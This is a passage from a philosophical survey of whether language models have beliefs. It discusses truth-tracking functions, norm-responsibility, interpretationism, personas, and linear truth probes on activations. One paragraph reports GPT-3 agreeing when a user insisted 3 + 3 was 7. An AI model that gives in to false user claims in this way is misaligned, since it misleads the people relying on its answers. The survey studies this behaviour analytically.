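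Unlike the judges in this example, real judges make mistakes, so a state that tracked what judges approve of would earn more reward than one that tracked the truth. This raises the question of which of the two training selected for. Millière and Buckner describe the same puzzle about a frog with a neural state that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever set it off, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Philosophers appeal to selection to explain why responding to a bee counts as an error.

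If the appeal to selection is right, whether training makes a model answerable to truth depends partly on how raters judge its answers. A rater who checks an atlas approves of "Canberra" as Australia's capital because it is true, so the truth helps to explain why training reinforced the state that produced the answer. If a rater goes by a hunch, the truth may not help explain this. Post-training is therefore more likely to produce truth-tracking functions on subjects where raters can check the answers, such as geography and arithmetic, than on subjects where they share a misconception.

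The selected-effects theory also weakens the case against beliefs in base models. Hofweber and colleagues say that a world model does not answer to truth because it is only a means to prediction. But natural selection does not favor truth for its own sake either. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a predator detector may serve an animal best by raising many false alarms, since missing one predator could be fatal. Those false alarms are still errors. If an animal's internal state can have the function of tracking predators as a means to survival, it is unclear why a model's internal state could not have the function of tracking facts as a means to predicting text.

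Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a limited version of this idea. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces. But Othello's fixed rules constrain every transcript, while ordinary text is much messier, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to have this effect only in limited domains. It would not have this effect in the corpus about Sydney, where a model would predict text better by tracking what people write about the capital than by tracking which city really is the capital.

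A truth-tracking function is not enough for belief. Edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex have such a function too, and nobody thinks they believe anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim about whether models have mental states. If their account is correct, post-training can remove the obstacle that Hofweber and colleagues found in base models. Whether the resulting states also play the role of beliefs in inference and action is a separate question.

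### Whether ChatGPT aims at truth

Cappelen and Dever make the bolder claim that ChatGPT aims at truth, and that it could have acquired this aim from its training text. They assume for the sake of argument that the people who wrote the text were trying to say true things. These writers' millions of separate intentions produced a largely true corpus, and training on that corpus produced a model whose output is largely true. Cappelen and Dever add that, besides making the model accurate, the writers' intentions help to make truth the network's own aim, because training makes the network a producer of text that resembles the corpus. They compare this to the way many children grow up, surrounded by people who mostly try to say what is true.

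Cappelen and Dever admit that the two standard explanations of how things come to have purposes, evolution and design, do not fit ChatGPT well. It has no evolutionary ancestors, and although its developers designed the training procedure, they did not choose the final weights as the designer of an orange juicer chooses its parts. They propose that an aim can also come from a developmental history, in which training keeps the weights that score well and reduces the influence of those that score badly. They think it would be unacceptably human-centred to say that feedback in evolution can create aims but feedback in training cannot.

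That parallel gives Cappelen and Dever less support than they need. In evolution, a feature's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. Pre-training preserves weights for predicting text, so that history alone seems to give the model the aim of predicting text, and the aim of truth has to come from the intentions of the people who wrote the text. If everyone who wrote "Sydney" in the imaginary corpus was sincere, Cappelen and Dever can say that the model aims at truth and misses, like the misinformed child. Hofweber and colleagues would say that pre-training gave it no such aim, because nobody selected the text for its truth.

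One reason to side with Hofweber and colleagues here is that the training text also contains novels, jokes and advertisements, whose authors wanted to entertain people or sell them things. If authors' intentions pass to the model, these intentions should too, and something else would have to determine which aim governs its answer to a question about Australia. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but then the best argument that the model aims at truth is much like Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

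The philosopher Emma Borg objects that the norm of a model's output is plausibility, because models mix plausible falsehoods with truths and then fabricate evidence for both. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and irrational, and talk a lot of bullshit, but most theorists still think that people aim at truth. This is a good reply to a complaint about how many errors models make, but Borg's objection can also be about the kind of errors. A system that aimed at plausibility would tend to be wrong in ways that sound right, such as answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. But people who guess "Sydney" also do so because it sounds right, so this kind of error does not clearly distinguish models from people either.

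### Following a norm and accepting it

So far, being answerable to truth has meant two things. A state is regulated for truth if some process tends to bring it into line with the facts. It is assessable by a norm of truth if it is correct when true and incorrect when false. A wishful belief that it will stay dry for a garden party is assessable but badly regulated. If Hofweber and colleagues are right about base models, an accurate world model is well regulated but not assessable by that norm. Some philosophers may also require believers to accept the norm as their own, so that they see a false belief as a mistake they made and should correct.

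Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, uses a similar contrast to explain how models take part in conversation. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its output to fit norms through learned patterns of behaviour. A norm-responsible agent recognises that the norms bind it, treats its claims as its own commitments and can be held to account for them. Leighton thinks current models are only norm-sensitive. When a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and agrees, but it may well say "Sydney" when asked again in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that the model adjusted its output without taking responsibility for the mistake.

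Leighton does not think written-out reasoning or a memory of past sessions makes a model norm-responsible. A model might reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma today and to the opposite answer tomorrow, with no pressure to reconcile the two. A model with a memory could retrieve its earlier answer without standing by it.

This contrast cannot establish that models lack beliefs, because Leighton takes that for granted. The repeated mistake is weak evidence in any case. A person with severe amnesia might learn at lunch that Canberra is the capital and forget it by evening, but they could still have believed it in the afternoon. Leighton also describes the analysis as one of current systems, but maintains that better training will not close the gap. Premise 1 covers future models, so it depends on the second claim, which is hard to defend. Leighton says that models lack, among other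 things, a stable tendency to defend, revise or retract earlier claims when they conflict with later ones. Developers could try to train a model to do that, and researchers could test whether the training worked.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a general test for whether a system is committed to a norm. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein holds that committed people criticise themselves, or accept criticism from others, when they fall short, and are prepared to try to do better. Someone can therefore be committed to fighting climate change while doing too little about it. A disposition to follow a norm is not enough for commitment, and neither is a disposition to acquire that disposition, since a person who could easily become addicted to a drug is not thereby committed to taking it.

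The test is for a capacity that Fleig-Goldstein calls meta-reflection, and claims is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment. A system has this capacity, relative to a goal, if it keeps doing as well as its limitations allow when those limitations change. To test for it, researchers could give the system more memory, less time or misleading information, and see whether it changes its strategy when the old one is no longer the best available. Most systems will adapt to some changes and fail to adapt to others. If B(x) is the set of limitations under which system x fails to adapt, then a has a stronger commitment than b when

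B(a) ⊂ B(b),

that is, when a fails under only some of the limitations that defeat b. A vegan who would eat meat only to avoid starving is more committed than one who would eat it to avoid starving or to be polite. But the definition does not rank the first vegan against someone who would eat meat only to be polite.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that, by this test, some language models have real but limited commitments to rational norms. GPT-3 would often agree if a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, while its successor, GPT-4, stuck to 6. One might object that a pocket calculator also sticks to 6 and has no commitment to anything. Fleig-Goldstein can answer that resisting an obstacle counts only if the obstacle makes the task harder. A user's insistence doesn't make addition harder for a calculator, but GPT-3's failure suggests that it does for language models.

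But a single sum is weak evidence. GPT-4 may have acquired only a disposition to resist false corrections in arithmetic, and Fleig-Goldstein says a disposition is not enough. A commitment to truth should hold across many subjects and obstacles, including ones unlike anything in training. Fleig-Goldstein also describes image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised and drew another. Newer systems handle that request better but still fail in similar ways.

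### Infants and dogs

For a mere constitutivist, it should be enough that a state can be assessed as correct or incorrect. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about post-training, some states of chat models meet this condition, and the structural premise is false on this view. When a state has the function of carrying accurate information, it malfunctions by representing something falsely. Such a malfunction makes the state incorrect, even though, as a defender of the premise could point out, a failing heart malfunctions without being incorrect about anything.

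Normativists can more easily deny that training makes a model answerable to truth. A heart has a function but violates no obligation when it fails, so they can accept that training gives a model's states a function and still deny that the model ought to avoid false belief. They then have to explain why the obligation applies to some systems and not others. Requiring believers to accept the norm as their own would exclude models, if Leighton is right about them. But it would also exclude toddlers, as would requiring sensitivity to the norm.

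A dog's guilty look is not evidence that dogs accept norms in Leighton's sense, though many owners think it shows that the dog knows it has done wrong. Fleig-Goldstein cites research in which dogs gave this look when they had done nothing wrong but expected a scolding. The look is better explained as an attempt to appease the owner.

Fleig-Goldstein's graded test is easier for dogs to pass. A dog that keeps leaving the food on the table alone as the temptation grows has a weak commitment to doing so, even if it learned this through rewards and punishments. But by the same test, some language models have weak commitments too. So a normativist who wants to include dogs and exclude models can't rely on Leighton's condition, which dogs appear to fail, or on Fleig-Goldstein's, which some models appear to pass.

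There is a similar dispute about reasoning. Millière and Buckner report that on some accounts, people reason only if they take their premises to support their conclusion. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject these accounts as too intellectual, because the accounts exclude much of the reasoning that animals may do and that people may do unconsciously. Leighton makes a similar objection to theories on which speaking a language requires complex intentions about what the listener will recognise. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" has no such intentions but still communicates. It would be odd to accept this objection for language and then require norm-responsibility for belief.

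Requiring believers to accept the norm may also lead to a regress. Fleig-Goldstein mentions the option that a normative commitment is itself a belief about what ought to be the case. If so, nobody could have a belief without already believing that beliefs ought to be true, and it is hard to see how a child could acquire a first belief. A defender could reply that a child acquires both beliefs at once, or that infants count as believers because they will later accept the norm. But neither reply explains how dogs could have beliefs, since dogs never come to accept the norm.

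*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by contrast, suggests that having beliefs and desires may require relatively little, unlike having conscious experiences. On this view, we can attribute beliefs to a model without implying that they are equivalent to human beliefs. A strict normativist will think this uses the word "belief" for something else. But anyone who attributes beliefs to dogs on the same terms needs a reason not to do so for models.

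The most promising reason may be that dogs and infants learn from their mistakes through contact with the world. A dog that finds nothing under the sofa looks for its ball somewhere else, without needing any idea of a norm. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so if it wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and answers from its weights alone, it has no way to find out that the capital is Canberra. But this difference does not hold for every language model. An assistant with a search tool can look up the capital, find that "Sydney" was wrong and change its answer, even if the change lasts only until the end of the conversation.

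## Arguments from how models behave

A philosopher who thinks that belief has no norm can set aside the dispute about training and truth and look at how models behave, as interpretationists and dispositionalists do. On their views, if a model behaves enough like something that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, then it has that belief, whatever is going on inside it. Philosophers disagree about how much behaviour is enough, and whether something other than belief explains it better.

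### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a rival explanation, comparing language models to libraries and printing presses. People use these "cultural technologies" to pass on information, and nobody thinks that a library believes what is in its books. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this idea bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

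A photocopied page about Shakespeare is meaningful because its author meant something by the words. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, and contrast it with the basic meaning of words that come straight from an agent. If models are like photocopiers, any meaning in their output must be derivative. But models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original for the meaning to come from.

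Lederman and Mahowald first solve this problem for the bibliotechnist. A program that picks single words at random from its training text might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would keep its meaning, but the sentence would be a fluke, like writing made by the wind in sand. A second program takes a sentence and swaps each name in it for another. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it has meaning because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

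A language model does something similar on a larger scale. It turns intelligible training text into intelligible output, and if its developers had trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence is enough for whole new sentences to inherit their meaning from human writing.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training text had used it for him. In another example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes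 it, so the things it names did not exist until it drew them.

According to a standard theory that goes back to Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to refer to something with it. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, the case is no more puzzling than a memoirist's pseudonym for an old friend. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

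A bibliotechnist could instead look for the intention in a person. The people who rated the model's answers during post-training are poor candidates, because Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task too. The developers look more promising, since a thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought of because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model to chat and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. On this view, only the first team's model could produce a meaningful name, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Coelho Mollo and Millière would find it less odd, since they already accept that two identical networks can differ in what they represent.

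The way readers understand the name is not enough to give it its meaning. Suppose frogs evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak happened to sound like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not have said anything.

The remaining candidate is the user, who asked for a new name and presumably intended it to refer to whoever the description fitted. Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would still refer to Robespierre if the same prompt had come about by chance, with no user behind it. A bibliotechnist can reasonably deny this, because if wind-blown writing means nothing, a name that nobody asked for or intended anything by may mean nothing either. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with the simpler reply that the new names only seem meaningful. So the argument from names raises a real difficulty for bibliotechnists,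 but it is not strong evidence for belief. It bears more directly on intention than on belief, because Kripke's theory requires an intention from someone who introduces a name.

### When belief explains behaviour

For interpretationists, it is enough that beliefs, desires and intentions explain a system's behaviour well, so they do not have to rely on invented names. Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts nothing, since we can tell when the apple has this desire only by seeing it fall. Atomic physics could in principle predict a friend's trip to a café very accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. The explanation that she wants coffee and thinks the café sells it predicts the trip nearly as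 accurately and takes only a moment to apply.

Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu. The model might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We could explain this answer accurately in terms of the model's weights, but the explanation would be far too long to use. If we instead say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, we can explain the answer in one line and predict most of what the model will write about Lu. We can do the same even when the model makes things up. If it writes, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, this kind of explanation would fail, and if that happened on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that the model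 had no beliefs.

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fails this test. It followed simple rules to produce canned replies, and we can predict those replies, including the mistakes, better from the rules than from any beliefs we might attribute to it. Some users may have thought that ELIZA had a mind, but interpretationists can say they were wrong because they mistook a poor explanation of its replies for a good one.

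The strongest rival to the hypothesis that a modern model believes that Lu is a professor is the hypothesis that it writes what a person with that belief would write. The two hypotheses are equally short and predict the same answers. Interpretationists can reply that anything that imitates such a person well enough, in enough circumstances, thereby has the belief. But this reply assumes interpretationism, so people who reject it still have a reason to doubt that the behaviour shows belief.

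*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about consciousness. Models learn to produce signs of pain by training on human text, whereas animals do not learn to show such signs by imitating other creatures in pain. This point is weaker for belief than for pain. An actor can scream without being hurt, but nobody can imitate an expert on Australian geography well enough to answer any question a listener might ask without having a lot of information about Australia. Still, someone can have information without believing it. A mapmaker who thinks the earth is flat could use a textbook to answer every question about a round earth correctly.

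### From answering a question to believing the answer

Cappelen and Dever start from an observation about ChatGPT and do not rely on any theory of belief. If you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the capital is Paris. They then argue from answering to belief and intention by these links:

- Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it.
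- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions.

The inference from knowledge to belief also supports premise 2, but Cappelen and Dever use it to argue that models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues resisted a similar argument by citing dictionaries and animal tracks. These examples are weaker objections to Cappelen and Dever's argument because dictionaries and tracks don't answer questions.

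Cappelen and Dever describe three sceptics who reject the inference at different steps. The Reductionist denies that models answer questions. The Atomist grants that they do but sees no reason to credit them with anything more. The Humanist accepts the inference in general but thinks models are too unlike people to have states such as knowledge. A defender of premise 1 who appeals to the norms of belief is a kind of Humanist, because those norms are supposed to apply to people's states and not to models'.

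Cappelen and Dever argue against the Reductionist that people are good at detecting minds. They would put our reliability well above 99 per cent, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. ELIZA did not fool people for long. A vice-president who mistook it for a person wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. People have talked to ChatGPT at far greater length and still judge that it answers them.

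But people's success in judging whether neighbours and refrigerators have minds is weak support for their verdict on ChatGPT. Until recently, only people could keep up a long, fluent conversation, so someone who judged only by fluent conversation would have had an excellent record too. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also recognise minds in fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This shows that we don't rely on bodies, but writers usually give such creatures the speech or behaviour of something with a mind.

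A Reductionist could instead say that people are only pretending when they treat a chatbot as answering them. Mallory (2023) develops a make-believe account of this sort in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that the pretence is hard to keep up, because companies design chatbots in ways that lead users to attribute minds to them in earnest. This is a good objection to the claim that users are pretending, but it leaves open whether what they sincerely say is true.

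The Atomist's position seems more defensible than Cappelen and Dever allow. Their Atomist, Adam, asks Claude for the capital of Spain and agrees that it has answered him, but denies that it knows the answer. They argue that Adam will struggle to find out what anyone knows, since teachers use correct test answers to find out what students know. They add that if Claude lacks knowledge, its long run of correct answers looks like an unexplained fluke. But Adam can explain the run by Claude's training. A satnav's correct directions are no fluke either, and drivers can rely on them without deciding whether it knows the way. Tests can still show what students know, because a teacher can take for granted that students are capable of belief, which is what is in dispute with Claude.

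Cappelen and Dever stress that their links are evidence, not definitions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent does not change our minds. Likewise, they argue, we can imagine machines that behave as if they understand but don't, and this gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands. This is a fair reply to far-fetched possibilities, but developers do in fact train models to reproduce human writing. That training could explain the models' behavior even if they don't understand, which makes the behavior much weaker evidence, as the knife would be if we learned that a film crew was shooting a murder scene in the house.

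The sceptic's best option is therefore to accept that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that this shows it knows things. Answering can mean just producing the right words in response to a question, which a calculator does too. It can also mean telling somebody something, which may well require belief, but simple observation does not show that ChatGPT does that. Cappelen and Dever could fairly ask what further evidence would satisfy such a sceptic, and dispositionalists have a detailed reply.

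### Belief as a pattern on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief depends only on how something is disposed to act, think and feel. Someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. He compares this pattern of dispositions to a personality trait. An extravert's brain produces their extraversion, but anything with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever it had inside.

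Schwitzgebel also gives a practical argument. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan acts, thinks and feels exactly as Trina does about them but has a very different internal architecture, so a strict philosopher says that Jordan's state is not a belief. When you shop for their birthday presents, a word for what Trina and Jordan share will be more useful than a word for what only Trina has. Schwitzgebel suspects that people have always used "belief" to mean what the two share.

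If Schwitzgebel is right, no fact about how a model is built can exclude belief directly, which undermines the structural premise. A model's structure would matter only if it kept the model from having the right dispositions. But he is one of the dispositionalists who count conscious reactions among those dispositions, so on his view something without any experiences could be at best a borderline believer.

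He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, so he proposes a second concept, belief*, which drops that requirement. Applied to the capital of Australia, his conditions say that a model believes* that it is Canberra if:

- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it often says so when this is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
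- it combines it with its other beliefs* to draw obvious conclusions, when these matter to what it is about to write;
- it keeps these dispositions unless it receives evidence against the claim.

For example, a model that met these conditions would tell a tourist who wanted to see the Australian parliament to go to Canberra, even if the tourist never mentioned capitals.

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models did not generally meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element was two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. But he thought that models were stable enough on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to have beliefs* about them. Both failures come from older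 models, and the one about waffles is not very damaging, since many people who have no settled view about waffles still believe that Paris is the capital of France.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually forget the asterisk they put on "believes" when they talk about machines. He imagines a nursing robot that puts a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away. At pill time it goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved the pills. Its users, he expects, will naturally say that it believed the pills were there. He is predicting how people will use the word, and he admits that, as we use it now, such a robot would be at best an in-between case.

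*Three frameworks for AI mentality* likewise recommends treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. The paper calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts because whether they apply depends little on how a system works inside. If belief does come in degrees, premise 1 becomes harder to defend, because showing that models fall short of human believers would not establish that they cannot have beliefs at all.

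### Games and long tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations, much of it from models' activations, is strong. They are less sure that models have the dispositions to act that belief requires, because beliefs and desires require each other. They quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. On this account, a state that carried information about Canberra but never helped serve any goal would not be a belief.

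Goldstein and Levinstein argue that being able to produce only text would not stop a model from having beliefs, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to systems that connect a language model to a robot arm, such as Google's PaLM-E, which could fetch a bag of potato chips on request.

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about games comes from Mei and colleagues (2024), who had versions of ChatGPT play games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. But ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this behaviour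 to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

Playing the responder may have taught ChatGPT-3 which offers people refuse, and it may have used this belief to protect its winnings. But people may also become more generous after seeing the other side of a bargain, and a model could reproduce that pattern from human writing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the game. For example, if a refusal no longer cost the proposer anything, a player who wanted money should stop making generous offers. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive, and want to know whether the strategies stay the same when the prompt changes.

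Coding agents provide better evidence of belief than single correct answers do. These agents are language models that can use tools such as a code editor and a file system, and they now carry out long software tasks largely on their own. An agent might read in a project's notes that dates are written with the day before the month. An hour later, it writes a function that imports dates in that order, then a test for the function. When the test fails on a file from an American supplier, the agent opens the file, sees that the month comes first and adds an exception. It has used one piece of information for several purposes and revised it in response to new evidence, which is much of what Schwitzgebel requires for belief*.

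Goldstein and Levinstein describe three complications. First, an agent's goals come from the user's instructions. Employees also get many of their goals from a manager, and their beliefs still explain how they pursue them. Second, they say that current agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. This applies less to systems that keep notes between sessions, and a belief can be real even if it lasts only for one session. Third, and most seriously, pre-training, post-training, developers' instructions and users' instructions all shape what an agent does, and may conflict. If its apparent goals are only a patchwork of tendencies, explaining its behaviour by what it wants and believes will work less well.

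An agent with no coherent goal would be unlikely to finish a long task, so finishing one is good evidence of dispositions that last for the length of the task. It is much weaker evidence that the same dispositions would survive a differently worded request. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

### Passive models and quasi-beliefs

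Agents also bear on the objection in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models*. Shanahan imagines Alice asking which country is south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and a simple question-answering system called BOT both answer Burundi. BOT's core is what he calls a bare-bones model, the next-word predictor without the system around it. He argues that knowing which word will probably complete a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing which country that neighbour is. For example, someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

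The example shows that these are different kinds of knowledge, though not that a model has only the first kind. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but denies that either literally knows or believes anything.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", a concern he traces to Wittgenstein's later philosophy. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he considers models nothing but text predictors, which therefore cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word fits situations like one where somebody wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and adjusts what they say. A bare-bones model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, and a chatbot can't go and look at the pot. Shanahan thinks the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens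 as developers add vision, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a body, which may be virtual.

A coding agent is partway up this scale. If it needs a file, it can look in the folder, find that the file is missing and change its plan. This is close to looking into the pot. Shanahan's caution therefore supports premise 1 for the bare-bones model, but not for every system that might be built around one. Even in the original paper, he said that such systems might one day warrant talk of beliefs.

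In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers offers a way to discuss what models do without settling whether they have beliefs. A system quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if we can interpret its behaviour, by some appropriate method, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. He argues that the systems people talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Programmers can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows without first agreeing on a theory of belief.

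Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that the term applies too easily, since ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Chalmers's definition avoids this result if an appropriate method of interpretation has to meet Lederman and Mahowald's criteria. ELIZA fails them because its simple rules explain its behaviour better. Congdon also thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether models have actual beliefs. That is right for the purposes of premise 1, because someone certain that models have no beliefs can still agree that they have quasi-beliefs.

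### What would hold the belief

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her flight to Canberra leaves at six, and the assistant plans her morning around this. At the same moment, the same model is taking part in thousands of other conversations. It has no information about the flight in any of them, but in nearly all of them it would say that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If there are beliefs here about the flight and the capital, it is not obvious that "the model" has both.

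The weights explain why all the conversations agree about the capital, so they are the natural place to look for that belief. But they stay the same when the user mentions her flight. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an objection to beliefs in the weights, which they take from the philosopher Grace Helton. According to Helton, you believe something only if you ought to change your mind in response to strong evidence against it, and you ought to do so only if you can. The weights cannot change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation, as when the user says that the flight has moved to eight and the assistant changes its plan. They suggest that Helton's argument might exclude lasting beliefs in the weights but allow short-lived ones in the activations.

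Helton argues from a norm of belief to a conclusion about what a believer must be able to do, a kind of step that the structural premise lacks. But if Goldstein and Levinstein are right, her argument does not show that a model in conversation has no beliefs.

Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company can run successive replies in the same conversation on different machines. An online shopping basket is likewise real even though the shop can move its contents to another server. On this view, the quasi-agent in the conversation about the flight could hold both beliefs, drawing on the weights for the capital much as a person draws on long-term memory. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar response to instability, in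 which a session of chess and a session of poetry may involve two agents, one of which wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry.

Others look to the character the model plays. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pre-training teaches a model many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has its own beliefs and goals. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a conversation in which the model's activations drifted from a region associated with the assistant to one associated with a different persona, Aura. What the paper calls the instance-persona view implies that the conversation contained two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produces a persona's behaviour, so the same Aura could appear in many conversations.

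The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that such characters exist only in the user's imagination. According to Keeling and Street (2026), he argues that several models may help produce one character in a single conversation, so there is no lasting thing with a mind that the character could be. The shopping basket example suggests that spreading the work over several machines is not a problem in itself. Birch's argument is stronger if the models differ, because it is hard to see what the character believes if one model would say "Canberra" and the next would say "Sydney".

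Asking the model does not help, because what it says about itself may reflect only what its developers trained it to mean by "I". *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for their weights, one running instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a preference.

The choice matters when a user asks the assistant to play a schoolteacher who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On the instance-persona view, the schoolteacher might be a separate mind that believes this for a few minutes. Most people would rather say that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra and is pretending. But this makes sense only if the assistant is more than another role, since, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out, role-play normally presupposes an agent playing the part. The user could test this by asking, in the middle of the game, for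 a real ticket to the Australian capital. If the assistant booked a flight to Canberra and then went back to teaching that the capital was Sydney, that would be good evidence that the same believer was doing both.

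## Experiments on models' internal states

An assistant playing a schoolteacher may write that Sydney is the capital of Australia while one of its internal states marks the sentence as false. Researchers look for such states by recording a model's activations as it processes text. The results matter most to representationalists, who think a model has beliefs only if it has internal states that play the right role.

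*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives a practical reason to examine a model's internal states as well. Economists can measure how confident people are by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that one would care about the money. Researchers can, however, change some of the numbers inside a model and run the same sentence again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

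### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that detects a piece of information in a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers collect sentences they can confidently label true or false. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and so only the last can reflect the whole sentence. They train the probe to distinguish true sentences from false ones using only these activations, then test it on activations from new sentences.

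The simplest kind is a linear probe, which looks for one direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that four training sentences produce these activations:

| Sentence | Label | Activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (4, 2) | 6 |
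| Cairo is in Egypt. | True | (2, 4) | 6 |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Cairo is in Peru. | False | (0, 2) | 2 |

The sum of the two numbers separates the true sentences from the false ones. Neither number does so alone, because in each position a 2 occurs once for a true sentence and once for a false one. One way to find this direction is to subtract the average of the false sentences, (1, 1), from the average of the true ones, (3, 3). The result, (2, 2), weights both numbers equally, and the dividing line runs where the two numbers for a sentence add up to 4.

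Many researchers fit the direction by logistic regression, which also yields a probability. In the version used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe takes a sentence's activations h, subtracts the average μ over all the training sentences, applies a weight to each number, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

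In the example, μ is (2, 2), and the weights w might be (1, 1). If the new sentence "Canberra is in Australia" has activations (1, 5), the probe outputs σ(−1 + 3) = σ(2), or about 0.88.

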